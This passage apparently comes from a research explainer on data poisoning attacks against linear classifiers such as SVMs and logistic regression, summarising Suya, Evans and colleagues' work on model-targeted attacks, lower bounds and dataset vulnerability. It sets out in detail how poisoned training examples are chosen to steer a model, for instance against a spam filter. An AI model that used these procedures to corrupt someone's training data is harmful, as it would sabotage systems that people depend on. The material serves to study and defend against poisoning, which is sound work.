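# David Evans's research on data poisoning attacks against machine learning

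## What data poisoning is and what Evans's group set out to learn

Data poisoning is an attack on machine learning in which someone changes what a model learns by adding or altering examples in its training data. Many systems learn from material that outsiders supply, such as emails, product reviews or malware samples, so an attacker can do this without breaking into the training program or the finished model. David Evans, a professor of computer science at the University of Virginia, worked with students and colleagues on three connected studies of how much damage a limited number of added examples can do.

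Fnu Suya, a doctoral student whom Evans and Yuan Tian advised jointly, led two of the papers. In *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, Suya, Saeed Mahloujifar, Anshuman Suri and colleagues (2020) built an attack that steers training towards a model the attacker has chosen. They presented it at the ICML conference in 2021. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Xiao Zhang and colleagues (2023) looked for reasons why poisoning barely harms some datasets. Evan Rose, then an undergraduate, led the work on why some groups within a dataset are easier to attack than others. It first appeared as an interactive article, *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility* (2022). Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) then added stronger attacks and more tests in a longer paper, *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility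 to Poisoning Attacks*.

### Poisoning a spam filter

Spam filtering is the usual example of data poisoning. In an early demonstration, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a filter that had been downloaded over 700,000 times. SpamBayes scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail, then combines the scores of the words in a new message. An organisation retrains the filter regularly, perhaps every week, on the mail its users have received, so anyone who can email those users can write part of the training set.

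The simulated attacker sent messages full of ordinary English words. Because the messages were junk, they entered the training set as spam, which raised the spam scores of the words in them. After retraining, the filter began to divert legitimate mail, which consists of ordinary words too. With 101 attack messages against a training set of 10,000, most users would have gained nothing by keeping the filter on.

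The 1% figure makes the attack look slightly more efficient than it was, because it counts messages rather than words. In one version, each attack message contained a whole dictionary of 98,568 words. When these messages made up 2% of the mail, they contained about seven times as many words as all the original messages combined. Evans's group also measures attacks by the number of added examples, although one example can have far more influence than its share of the data suggests.

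Spammers also use an older trick, which researchers call evasion. They disguise the message, for instance by misspelling the words that would mark it as spam. Evasion alters an input after training has finished, and the spammer has to repeat it for every message. Poisoning changes the filter itself, so it can affect mail that the attacker did not write.

### Linear classifiers and hinge loss

All three studies concern linear learners, which classify by a weighted sum. Each input becomes a list of numbers, x, called its features. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant b. This gives a score written w·x + b, where w is the list of weights. A positive score puts the input in class +1 and a negative score in class −1. The inputs that score zero form the decision boundary, which is a straight line when there are two features and a flat surface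 when there are more.

Training picks w and b so as to make the total loss small, where loss is a number for how badly the model fits an example. A support vector machine (SVM), the linear learner that appears most often in these studies, uses the hinge loss:

max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b))

Here y is the example's label, +1 or −1. A toy spam filter might count the words "prize" and "meeting", with weights 2 and −1, b = −0.5, and +1 standing for spam. A spam message with one "prize" scores 1.5, so its loss is max(0, 1 − 1.5) = 0. Adding one "meeting" lowers the score to 0.5, so the filter is only narrowly right and the loss is 0.5. If an attacker inserts a message with one "prize" and the label "legitimate", then y = −1 and the loss is 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. If that message contains "prize" ten times instead, the score is 19.5 and the loss is 20.5.

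An attacker can exploit the last case because hinge loss has no upper limit. Training can sometimes lower the total loss by moving the boundary a long way to fit one extreme example. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) note in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* that a single poisoned point can in some cases change an undefended model arbitrarily.

Regularisation limits this to some extent by adding a penalty, (λ/2)‖w‖², which grows with the squares of the weights. The constant λ sets the penalty's strength. The squared weights in the toy filter sum to 5, so the penalty is 0.225 with λ = 0.09, the value that Suya and colleagues used for most of their datasets in 2023. Fitting a few extreme examples more closely with larger weights then helps only if the improvement in fit outweighs the increase in the penalty.

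Logistic regression, the other linear learner in the studies, computes the same kind of score but uses a smoother loss that approaches zero without reaching it. Both losses are convex, so training cannot get stuck in a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. An attacker who knows the data can therefore work out what the victim will learn, and researchers may be able to prove things about it.

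Suya and colleagues argued in 2020 that poisoning was still not fully understood even for such simple models, and that many industrial applications still relied on them because they take little computing power to run and are easy to debug. According to the 2023 dataset paper, linear models also compete well in malware detection and recommendation systems. The paper also mentions a common hybrid, in which a large pretrained network turns images into features and a linear model does the final classification.

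### The attacker's goals and powers

Attackers differ in what they want the trained model to get wrong. An indiscriminate attack aims to raise the error over all inputs. Steinhardt and colleagues compare it to a denial-of-service attack, and the dictionary emails fit that description because the victim ends up switching the filter off. At the other extreme, a targeted attack aims to make the model get one known input wrong. Nelson and colleagues imagined a contractor who wants a rival's bid to land in the spam folder and sends junk mail containing the rival's name, products and staff. When the attacker was well informed, the attack kept the chosen email out of the inbox 90% of the time.

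The subpopulation attack, which Jagielski, Hand and Oprea introduced in 2019, falls between the two. It is meant to cause errors on one defined group of inputs and have little effect on the rest. *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility* gives the examples of a malware family whose author wants it to pass as harmless and a type of job applicant whom someone wants a screening model to favour or reject. Evans's group regards this kind of attack as more realistic than either extreme. It is also harder to notice than an indiscriminate attack, because overall accuracy hardly changes.

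A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model during training that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. None of the three studies tests backdoors, and the 2020 paper lists them as future work.

The rules for the attacker are much the same throughout, and they follow a game that Steinhardt and colleagues set out:

1. The victim has a clean training set. Training on it alone would produce the clean model.
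2. The attacker, who knows that data and the whole training procedure, writes a set of poisoned examples.
3. The victim trains on both sets together and gets the induced model.

The poisoning budget, ε, is the maximum number of poisoned examples the attacker may add, as a fraction of the size of the clean training set. With 13,007 clean images and ε = 3%, the attacker may add 390. These examples must come from a constraint set, which for images usually means they must have valid pixel values. A tighter constraint set can greatly reduce the worst loss. In the example above, it would fall from 20.5 to 4.5 if the toy filter accepted no more than two occurrences of "prize" per message. Within the constraint set, the attacker can choose the labels as well as the features, which the spammers attacking SpamBayes could not do.

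Suya and colleagues concede that full knowledge of the training data may be unrealistic in many settings. They assume it to concentrate on one aspect of poisoning, and because many earlier studies did the same. They say they allow any features and labels so that they can analyse the worst case, and full knowledge makes the test harsher still. A model that withstands the best possible attack by an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one who knows less and faces the same constraints. Steinhardt and colleagues also argue from computer security, where relying on secrecy is poor practice and determined attackers often reverse-engineer what they need. However, an attack that succeeds with full knowledge might do much less damage if the attacker had to guess at the data.

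The attacker can add examples but cannot remove or edit existing ones. This restriction is practical because systems constantly take in new data, whereas changing stored data would typically require administrative access. The worst case therefore covers only attackers who add examples.

### The datasets

Four datasets recur in the experiments, each used for a binary classification task. The sizes for Adult, MNIST 1–7 and Dogfish come from the 2020 paper, which uses a subset of Adult with equal numbers of each class. The Enron sizes come from Steinhardt and colleagues.

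| Dataset | What the classifier decides | Training examples | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Whether a person in US census data earns more than $50,000 a year | 15,682 | 57 |
| MNIST 1–7 | Whether a handwritten digit is a 1 or a 7 | 13,007 | 784 pixels |
| Dogfish | Whether a photograph shows a dog or a fish, using features from a pretrained image network | 1,800 | 2,048 |
| Enron | Whether an email is spam | 4,137 | 5,166 words |

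MNIST contains all ten digits, and the 2023 dataset paper also uses the pairs 4–9 and 6–9.

### Attacks before 2021

Choosing effective poison is hard because the attacker can influence the model's errors only indirectly, by changing the data it learns from. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) copied a training image, flipped its label, and repeatedly made the slight change to its pixels that would most increase the retrained model's loss on held-out data, until the loss stopped rising. In one run, these changes straightened the foot of a 7 until it resembled a 1. In the example runs they report, a single poisoned image raised the classification error from 2–5% to 15–20%.

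Those models had only 100 training images each, so one image was already 1% of the data. Suya and colleagues later criticised tests on such small samples, and the full set of 1s and 7s was hard to poison. The method can also miss the most damaging position for a poisoned example, because the victim's error has many local maxima and the method stops at the nearest one. When Steinhardt and colleagues ran a gradient attack against a model with a defence, it did clearly worse than their own method and seemed to get stuck at a local maximum.

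Their method, the min-max attack, replaces the attacker's real aim with one that is easier to compute. The attacker wants high loss on clean data. Steinhardt and colleagues maximise the loss on clean and poisoned data together, which can never be smaller, since no example has negative loss. The attacker and the learner are now pulling the same number in opposite directions. In each round the algorithm finds the permissible example with the highest loss under the current model, adds it to the poison, and adjusts the model a little to reduce the loss. The procedure also yields a ceiling on the damage:

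worst-case loss ≤ average clean loss + ε × (highest loss on any permissible example)

The right-hand side can be computed for any model, and the algorithm searches for the model that minimises it. The upper bound is approximate because it assumes that loss on the training data is close to loss on new data, and that the defence, which discards examples far from the centre of their class, removes little important clean data. The attack was strong in some cases. On a set of film reviews, it raised the test error from 12% to 23% with ε = 3%, even though the defender knew the true class centres. But it is useful only to indiscriminate attackers, because it raises only total loss.

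*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) uses a different method, the KKT attack. It is named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which the solution of an optimisation problem must satisfy. When training has finished, the pulls of all the examples on the weights, together with the pull of the regularisation, cancel out. So the attacker first picks the model that training should produce, then computes the net pull of the clean data at that model and looks for poisoned examples that cancel it. With two classes, two distinct poisoned examples are enough in principle, one from each class and repeated as often as necessary.

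The KKT attack splits the attacker's problem into choosing a target model that would do the damage and finding poisoned examples that produce it. Because the attacker's goal is built into the target model, the same method can be used for an indiscriminate attack or a subpopulation attack. Suya and colleagues kept this split but objected that the KKT attack needs the number of poisoned examples in advance, works only for certain losses, and gives no guarantee of how many examples will bring training to the target. Their own attack adds examples one at a time, and they prove that the induced model converges to the target.

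### The limits of poisoning

When one of these attacks does little harm, the experiment does not show whether the data are hard to poison or the attack is weak. Better search methods alone could not resolve this. In *Congratulations, Dr. Suya!*, the group announced Suya's doctoral thesis, *On the Limits of Data Poisoning Attacks*, and Suya's *Research Statement* presents all three studies as an exploration of those limits.

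A successful attack shows that poisoning can do at least a certain amount of damage. Finding the limit also requires a mathematical argument that no attack could do more, and that argument must cover every set of examples the attacker might add, including sets that no existing algorithm would find.

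## An attack that steers training towards a chosen model

In their 2021 ICML paper, Suya and colleagues studied how many examples an attacker must add to turn the victim's model into a particular model chosen by the attacker. Their attack finds a number of examples that is enough to get close to the chosen model, and they also proved a minimum number that any attack needs to produce a given model exactly.

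### Choosing a target, then inducing it

Like the KKT attack, the new attack starts from a target model and searches for poisoned examples that lead training to it. An attack that works directly on the attacker's goal needs a new optimisation for each goal, which tends to be hard for complex goals.

To find target models, Suya and colleagues borrowed a rough method from Koh, Steinhardt and Liang. The attacker takes training examples that the clean model fits badly, flips their labels, adds several copies of each to the training data and trains a model on the result. Varying the examples and the number of copies produces a range of inaccurate models, from which the attacker can keep one with roughly the right error rate. This is already a poisoning attack, but it is inefficient. Suya and colleagues report that it took 8,648 flipped examples to reach about 10% error on MNIST 1–7.

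Their own contribution is the procedure for finding the poison:

1. Train a model on the clean data and the poison found so far.
2. Search the constraint set for the example on which this model's loss most exceeds the target's loss.
3. Add that example to the poison and go back to step 1.

The min-max attack also works in rounds, but it adds whichever example the current model fits worst. The model-targeted attack looks for examples that the target model fits well and the current model fits badly. An example that both models fit equally badly is useless, because moving to the target would not reduce the loss on it.

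For a small example, suppose the model is a single number m, the loss on an example x is (x − m)², and there are 100 clean examples with mean 0. Training returns the average of the data, so the clean model is 0. The attacker wants a target model of 0.5 and may add only values between −1 and 1. At the start, an example at 1 has a loss of 1 under the clean model and 0.25 under the target. This difference of 0.75 is the largest any permitted value gives, so the attack adds a 1, which remains the best choice in every later round. After 50 additions the model is 50/150, or one third, and after 100 it is exactly 0.5.

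The quantity that the attack looks for in step 2 also measures how far it still has to go. Suya and colleagues call it the loss-based distance:

d = the largest value, over all permitted examples, of (loss of the induced model − loss of the target model)

In the one-number case, d falls from 0.75 to 0.19 after 50 additions and to 0 after 100. When d is small, the induced model fits no permitted example much worse than the target does. The target may still fit some permitted examples much worse than the induced model does, because d can change if the two models swap places. For hinge loss, however, Suya and colleagues prove that a small d in one direction implies a small d in the other, and that the two models' weights are close.

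The attacker can stop when d falls below a chosen value, when the budget runs out or when the model's accuracy is low enough. The attack retrains the model after every addition, but all the experiments could run on an ordinary laptop. Adding two copies of each example per round roughly halved the running time on MNIST 1–7 and lowered the success rate by at most 0.7%.

### Why the induced model converges

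Theorem 1 gives a limit on the distance that remains after the attack has added up to T examples:

d = (α(T) + L(target; clean data) − L(clean model; clean data)) / (Tγ)

L(model; data) is a model's total loss on a dataset. The two L terms together measure how much worse the target fits the clean data than the clean model does. In the one-number case this is 100 × 0.25 = 25.

The term α(T) comes from online learning, the study of learners that must commit to a model before they see each new example. A learner's regret is its total loss minus that of the best single model chosen in hindsight, and α(T) is an upper limit on this regret. Step 1 of the attack uses a simple strategy called follow-the-leader, which always picks the model with the lowest total loss on the examples seen so far.

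Leaving regularisation aside, the proof treats the clean data as the first round and each poisoned example as one more. Over all the rounds, the induced models' total loss can exceed the target's by at most the regret, α(T), because the target cannot beat the best model in hindsight. In the first round, the clean model's loss is lower than the target's by the difference between the two L terms. In each later round, the induced model's loss exceeds the target's by the largest possible margin, because the attack picks the example that maximises it. These T margins can therefore add up to no more than α(T) plus the clean model's first-round advantage. Dividing by T gives a limit on the average margin, and at least one of the models must do as well as the average. The guarantee therefore covers the best model induced during the attack, which may not be the last.

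For d to shrink to zero, regret must grow more slowly than T. Suya and colleagues show that regret grows like log T if the slope of the loss is bounded and the regulariser is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as steeply as some parabola. The usual squared-weight penalty is strongly convex. Regret grows at the same rate if the loss is strongly convex and the regulariser is convex. In both cases, d falls on the order of log T / T. Without strong convexity, the weights can jump from one round to the next and the attack may never settle.

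In the preprint's abstract, Suya and colleagues describe the distance as inversely proportional to the square root of the number of poisoned examples. They prove a faster rate in the body. At T = 10,000, log T / T is about 0.0009, while 1/√T is 0.01. They dropped the square root from the published abstract, so log T / T is the rate to cite.

The other change concerns γ, which accounts for regularisation. It equals 1 without regularisation and is smaller with it, which weakens the guarantee. The preprint required only that the target be attainable, meaning that training with the victim's regularisation could produce it from some dataset. This still allows γ = 0, in which case the theorem guarantees nothing. The published version requires the target to be attainable under regularisation 1 + δ times as strong, for some δ above zero, so γ is at least δ/(1 + δ). The guarantee could still be weak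 for a target that only just meets this condition. With δ = 0.1, for example, the lower bound on γ is only about 0.09.

Theorem 1 also helps the attacker choose a target model. Among models that make the desired errors, one that fits the clean data better should need fewer poisoned examples.

### The fewest examples that could work

Theorem 2 approaches the problem from below. It rests on the fact that training returns the model with the lowest total loss. Suppose that n poisoned examples make training return the target. Leaving out regularisation, the target must then do at least as well as any rival model on the clean and poisoned data together:

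L(target; clean) + L(target; poison) ≤ L(rival; clean) + L(rival; poison)

Moving the terms around gives

L(target; clean) − L(rival; clean) ≤ L(rival; poison) − L(target; poison)

The right-hand side is a sum over n poisoned examples. None of them can contribute more than the loss-based distance from the rival to the target, d(rival, target). Therefore

n ≥ (L(target; clean) − L(rival; clean)) / d(rival, target)

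The numerator is the rival's lead on the clean data, and the denominator is the most that one poisoned example can reduce that lead. Regularisation adds a term to each but does not change the argument. Every rival gives a valid lower bound, so the attacker can try many and keep the highest. The models that the attack produces along the way are convenient rivals, because the attack already computes their denominators in step 2.

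In the one-number case, the clean model leads the target by 25 and one poisoned example can recover at most 0.75, so the attacker needs at least 33.3 examples. Using the model after 50 additions as the comparison model raises this bound to 71.4, because its lead is only 13.9 but one example can recover at most 0.194. As the comparison model approaches 0.5, the bound approaches 100, the number of examples the attack uses, so no other attack could reach the target with fewer.

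With 200 clean examples instead of 100, every lead doubles, and so does the number of poisoning examples the attacker needs. That number is a fixed proportion of the clean data, here 100%. It also depends on the values the poisoning examples can take. If any value were allowed, a single example at 50.5 would move the average of the original 100 to 0.5. The denominator would have no upper limit, so the bound would fall to zero.

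### Tests against the KKT attack

Suya and colleagues ran their attack until d fell below a set value, then gave the KKT attack the same target model and number of poisoning examples. They also tested both attacks with 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of that number. On Adult, they divided the data into 20 clusters and chose the low-income members of three clusters, all of whom the clean model classified correctly. Each target model classified everyone in the chosen group as high-income. On MNIST 1–7 and Dogfish, the target models had higher overall error rates than the clean model.

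The table gives selected results at the full number of examples. Accuracy is measured on the attacked group for Adult and on all test data for the other two datasets. Lower accuracy means a more successful attack.

| Victim and data | Target | Poisoned examples | Lower bound | Accuracy under KKT | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, Adult | Group 0 | 1,866 | 1,667 | 15.4% | 0.5% |
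| SVM, Adult | Group 2 | 2,163 | 1,863 | 20.3% | 0.3% |
| Logistic regression, Adult | Group 1 | 1,630 | – | 95.8% | 0.5% |
| SVM, MNIST 1–7 | 10% error | 5,458 | 3,850 | 90.2% | 90.2% |
| SVM, MNIST 1–7 | 15% error | 6,192 | 4,904 | 82.7% | 85.9% |
| SVM, Dogfish | 10% error | 32 | 15 | 90.3% | 89.8% |
| Logistic regression, Dogfish | 30% error | 181 | – | 99.5% | 72.5% |

The new attack's clearest advantage is on logistic regression, where KKT often achieved almost nothing. For this loss, the problem KKT must solve is highly non-convex. Step 2 of the new attack is also harder, because the search can miss the best example. Even so, an approximate search using gradient steps from several random starts worked well. The lower bound requires the true maximum, so Suya and colleagues don't report one for logistic regression.

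The two attacks are closer against SVMs. For the 15% error target on MNIST 1–7, KKT did better with the full number of examples, lowering accuracy to 82.7%, compared with 85.9% for the new attack. With 80% of the examples, KKT left accuracy at 98.3%, while the new attack lowered it to 92.7%. KKT was erratic on group 0 of Adult, where accuracy was 1.1% with 80% of the examples and rose to 15.4% with all of them. If an attacker ran KKT at several sizes and kept the best result, the two attacks would be nearly level on that group. On group 2, KKT's best result at any size was 15.9%.

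Suya and colleagues attribute KKT's unsteadiness to its design: it is meant to reproduce the target exactly using copies of only two distinct examples, and there are often too few copies to do this. Their attack is designed only to get close to the target. On group 0, its final distance from the target was less than 2% of KKT's, measured both by loss and by ordinary distance between the weights.

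The lower bounds in the table apply to the model that the attack induced, because Theorem 2 covers only exact reproduction and the attack stops short of the original target. On group 0, the bound is 89% of the number of poisoning points used, so the attack was close to optimal for producing that model. On Dogfish, it is about half. Suya and colleagues think better attacks probably exist for MNIST 1–7 and Dogfish, since the bound peaked midway through the run and did not rise again. This is weak evidence, because they computed the bound only from models along the attack's path, and a different model might give a higher one.

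The number of poisoning examples needed differs greatly between datasets. Reducing an SVM's accuracy to about 90% took 5,458 examples on MNIST 1–7, or 42% of the clean data, but 32 on Dogfish, or 1.8%. The attacks used different stopping distances (0.1 and 2.0) but ended at almost the same accuracy. In its 2023 paper, the group investigates why some datasets require so many more examples than others.

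### A cheaper target for the same goal

An attacker who wants 10% error does not care which model has it. Theorem 2 bounds the number of poisoning points needed to produce one specific model, and another model with the same error rate may require far fewer.

In the appendix to the preprint, Suya and colleagues changed the method for finding targets so that it kept updating the model used to pick badly fitted examples, instead of always using the clean model. For 10% error on MNIST 1–7, this produced a target with almost the same accuracy as before but a total loss on the clean data of 3,233 instead of 4,941. Getting within 0.1 of the new target took 2,432 poisoned examples, compared with 5,810 for the old target in the same experiment. That is well below 3,850, the lower bound in the table for a model with the same level of error. The bound is still correct for the model it describes, but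 an attacker can cause that much error with fewer examples by choosing a different target.

The reduction in poison also fits Theorem 1, which suggests that targets with a lower loss on clean data need less of it. With such a target, the attack could beat methods that optimise the attacker's goal directly. It cut an SVM's accuracy on MNIST 1–7 to 84.3% when the target model had 15% error and the poison equalled 30% of the clean data. With the same amount of poison, the min-max attack cut accuracy only to 92.9%, after Suya and colleagues had removed its precautions against defences and restricted it to valid pixel values. They still chose targets with a heuristic, however, and left a systematic method to later work.

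Suya and colleagues also did not test the attack against defences. A defence that rejects unusual examples would shrink the set that step 2 can search, so the attack would probably need more poisoned examples. The convergence proof assumes a convex loss, so it does not cover neural networks, although they ran exploratory tests on some.

### Poisoning ratios that rule a model out

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, found another way to tell when a target cannot be reached. They started from the condition that the KKT attack uses, which is that the gradients from the clean and poisoned examples cancel at the target weights. For many classifiers, they derived a threshold τ on ε, the ratio of poisoned to clean examples. If ε is below τ, no set of poisoned examples can produce the target, however extreme their features are.

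For logistic regression the threshold is simple:

τ = g / 0.28 (or zero, if g is negative)

Here g is the average rate at which the loss on clean examples rises as all the target's weights grow in proportion. It is usually positive, because a harmful target tends to make confident mistakes on clean data, and larger weights make those mistakes worse. Training will settle on the target only if the total loss on the poisoned examples falls as fast as the total loss on the clean ones rises. Scaling up the weights barely reduces the loss on an example that the target already classifies correctly with great confidence, and it does not change the loss on an example at the decision boundary. Between these extremes, the loss on a single example can fall at a rate of at most about 0.28. If g is 0.14, the attacker therefore needs roughly one poisoned example for every two clean ones.

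The reasoning behind Theorem 2 gives the same threshold if the rival is the target with very slightly smaller weights. This corrects a remark by Suya and colleagues, who took a lower bound of zero to mean that a few poisoned examples, possibly one, would be enough. With unlimited features, the models along the attack's path can all give a bound of zero while the shrunken target gives a large one. Their remark does hold for squared loss, as the single example at 50.5 shows. Lu and colleagues prove that least-squares regression with unlimited inputs has no threshold.

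Lu and colleagues checked the logistic regression formula on a toy dataset with two features, which the clean model classified perfectly. A refined version of the KKT attack could reduce accuracy to zero only once ε reached the target's threshold, τ. When the attacker must also respect a constraint set, reaching τ is still necessary but may not be enough, and the same is true for neural networks. Like Theorem 2, the threshold applies to one set of weights, so an attacker may be able to avoid it by choosing another target.

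*Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to transport systems, where models often have to obey physical constraints. Its attack alters existing examples instead of adding new ones.

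## Why some datasets resist poisoning

The same poisoning budget can raise a model's error more than ten times as much on one dataset as on another. In a 2023 paper, Suya and colleagues tested four attacks on SVMs with no defence and a poisoning budget of ε = 3%. The most effective attack on each dataset raised the error from 1.2% to 3.6% on MNIST 1–7 (2.4 percentage points) and from 2.9% to 34.8% on Enron (31.9 points). The four were the min-max, KKT and model-targeted attacks, and the influence attack, which adjusts poisoned examples step by step to raise the victim's loss. They usually did about equally well on the same dataset.

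Suya and colleagues tried to work out what the best possible attack on MNIST 1–7 could do, to find out whether the dataset is hard to poison or the known attacks are weak.

Test error alone overstated the damage on Dogfish, a dataset with few examples and many features. The poisoned model's error reached 31.8% on the test data but only 6.5% on the clean training data, because the attacker had access to the test data and had in effect fitted the poison to it. Suya and colleagues therefore took both sets into account and put the poisoned error at 8.7%.

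### The best possible attack

An optimal attack is the choice of poisoned examples, within the budget and the constraint set, that gives the induced model the highest possible error on new data. Suya and colleagues define it for a practical setting, where the victim has a particular training set, and for a theoretical one, where probability distributions replace both the clean data and the poison, which makes the problem easier to analyse.

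Theorem 4.3 shows that, with enough clean data, the worst error an attacker can cause on the actual training set is very likely to be close to the worst error in the theoretical setting. The theorem requires a strongly convex loss, which the usual regularisation provides. It also requires that a small change in the model changes its error only slightly, and that the average loss on a large sample is close to the true average for every model at once.

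According to Theorem 4.5, using the whole poisoning budget is never worse for the attacker than using part of it. Suppose the attacker needs only 2% poison to produce the most harmful model and the budget is 3%. The attacker can fill the rest with examples drawn from the clean data and the existing poison, in the proportions they already have. Every part of the total loss then grows by the same factor, so training returns the same model. This works if the constraint set contains the clean data, as it normally does when the victim has no defence.

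The theorem also provides a quick check on real attacks, since an optimal attack never does less damage when the poisoning budget ε grows. Several of the attacks on Enron did less damage at higher ε, so they cannot have been optimal. Better tuning might have fixed this, but the results show that the best known attacks fall short of optimal even on a dataset where they do enormous damage.

### Two classes on a line

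Suya and colleagues found the exact optimal attack for a much simpler problem, in which each input is a single number x. The two classes are equally common, and their values follow Gaussian distributions (bell curves) with the same standard deviation, σ. Class −1 has mean m₁, and class +1 has a higher mean, m₂. The attacker can add training points with any value between −u and u and either label. The victim minimises hinge loss, but the classifier's weight can only be +1 or −1, so training determines where the boundary goes and which side of it is positive.

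Theorem 5.3 shows that the attacker needs at most two kinds of example: the value u labelled −1 and the value −u labelled +1. Each lies as far as possible on the wrong side for its label. If u is large enough, these examples can reverse the classifier, so that it calls low values positive. Otherwise, the attacker can only shift the boundary, and does best by putting all the poison at one end.

Take means of −2 and 2, with σ = 1 and ε = 3%. The clean model puts the boundary at 0 and has an error of 2.3%. Now let the attacker put half the poison at each end. Under the clean model, every poisoned example has a loss of 1 + u, whereas the reversed model fits them all with no loss. On clean data, the average loss is 0.083 for the clean model and 3.000 for the reversed one. Training can therefore prefer the reversed model once

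0.083 + 0.03 × (1 + u) ≥ 3.000

This requires u to be at least about 96. The error then jumps to 97.7%, because the reversed model misclassifies every point that the clean model classified correctly. Below that threshold, the attacker can move the boundary by only about 0.12, which raises the error from 2.28% to 2.36%.

With means of −0.5 and 0.5, the classes overlap much more, and reversing the classifier increases the average loss on clean data less, from 0.698 to 1.529, so u needs to be only about 27. Reversal raises the error from 30.9% to 69.1%. If u is too small for reversal, the best shift again adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to the error.

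Both thresholds are far outside the range of the clean data. In the case with means of ±2, nearly all clean values lie between −5 and 5, so even a crude limit on inputs would prevent reversal. However, the jump is sudden partly because the size of the weight is fixed. Suya and colleagues also simulated the more realistic case where the weight varies, for which they have no theorem. There, the error rose gradually once u was large enough, and it rose more when the classes overlapped more. Extreme poison pushes training towards a smaller weight, because that reduces the loss on the poison. A small change in the constant b then moves the boundary much further.

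### Three measures and a ceiling

To apply these ideas to data with many features, Suya and colleagues reduce each input to the single number w·x, using the weights of the clean model. They then measure three things:

- **Projected separability (Sep)** is the distance between the two classes' average values of w·x.
- **Projected standard deviation (SD)** is the spread of w·x within the classes.
- **Projected constraint size (Size)** is the difference between the highest and lowest w·x that any permitted example can have.

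The toy spam filter from earlier had weights of 2 for "prize" and −1 for "meeting". If the average spam message contains one "prize" and the average legitimate message one "meeting", their values of w·x are 2 and −1, so Sep is 3. If a message can contain up to ten of each word, w·x runs from −10 to 20 and Size is 30. Limiting each word to two occurrences cuts Size to 6 without affecting ordinary messages.

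Doubling all the weights and the constant b would double all three measures without changing any classification, so Suya and colleagues compare datasets by the ratios Sep/SD and Sep/Size. Poisoning should be harder when either ratio is high. A high Sep/SD means few clean examples lie near the boundary, where a small shift would misclassify them. A high Sep/Size means the attacker cannot go far beyond the ordinary distance between the classes.

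Theorem 5.7 supports this with a ceiling on the error that any attack can cause:

risk ≤ clean loss + ε × ℓ(Size)

Risk is the induced model's error rate on new data, and clean loss is the clean model's average loss. For hinge loss, ℓ(Size) is 1 + Size, and no poisoned example can have a higher loss than this under the clean model, provided the clean model's boundary passes through the range of permitted inputs. The bound is the one Steinhardt and colleagues used for the min-max attack, applied to the clean model rather than the model that minimizes it. It limits the error rate as well as the loss because hinge loss is never below the error rate.

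With a clean loss of 0.05, ε = 3% and a Size of 10, the ceiling is 0.05 + 0.03 × 11 = 0.38, so no attack can push the error above 38%. With a Size of 100, the ceiling is 3.08, which rules out nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1. In this example, the ceiling passes 1 once Size exceeds about 31.

Suya and colleagues also searched for the model that gives the lowest ceiling on overall error. The ceiling was 20.1% for MNIST 1–7, where the best attack achieved 3.6% error, and 34.9% for Dogfish, where the best attack achieved 8.7%. These ceilings are approximate, and the real worst case may be much lower because hinge loss can greatly exceed the error rate. Still, they don't rule out an attack on MNIST 1–7 several times as damaging as any tested. Even a low ceiling on overall error would not necessarily protect a particular group of inputs or prevent a backdoor.

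If the constraint set has no limits, one poisoned example can be enough to produce any target in least-squares regression, as Hoang also proves in *The poison of dimensionality* (2024). Hoang states the same result for logistic regression, but the example in the proof does not generally have the required gradient, and Lu and colleagues' threshold rules out the result for many targets. If the features are limited, a single example cannot produce every target in either kind of regression.

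### How well the measures fit real datasets

The table gives the results for SVMs with ε = 3%. Suya and colleagues made Filtered Enron by removing the 3% of Enron examples nearest the clean model's boundary.

| Dataset | Clean error | Increase from poisoning (points) | Sep/SD | Sep/Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
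| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The three datasets that poisoning harmed least have the highest values of both ratios, and the two Enron datasets have by far the lowest. The clean model's error is a poor predictor of how much error poisoning adds. Poisoning adds the most error on Filtered Enron, where the clean model makes almost no mistakes, and only 3.2 percentage points on Adult, where the clean model gets more than a fifth of the examples wrong.

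The good fit for Adult depends on which examples are included in the calculation. Suya and colleagues used only test examples that the clean model classified correctly, because an increase in error comes mainly from those examples. With all test examples included, Adult's Sep/SD falls from 9.65 to 1.45, close to Enron's 1.15, although poisoning did about a tenth as much damage to Adult as to Enron. They found that measures based on all the examples track the total error after poisoning better than they track the increase in error. Using only correctly classified examples is reasonable, but it removes the examples that show how much Adult's classes overlap.

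The measures are better at sorting datasets into broad groups than at predicting the damage. Dogfish has a higher Sep/SD than MNIST 4–9, but poisoning increased its error slightly more, which fits its lower Sep/Size. For logistic regression, Adult has a lower Sep/SD than Dogfish, even though poisoning added 2.5 points of error on Adult and 6.8 on Dogfish. No formula combines the two ratios into a predicted error. The seven datasets come from only four original collections, and the increases were measured with known attacks, so the true worst case may be much higher.

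Suya and colleagues call their work an initial step and claim that their findings "largely explain" the variation between datasets. That phrase fairly describes the pattern in the table, but it would be too strong as a claim that the measures determine how vulnerable a dataset is. They say themselves that these results show correlation, not causation.

### Changing one factor at a time

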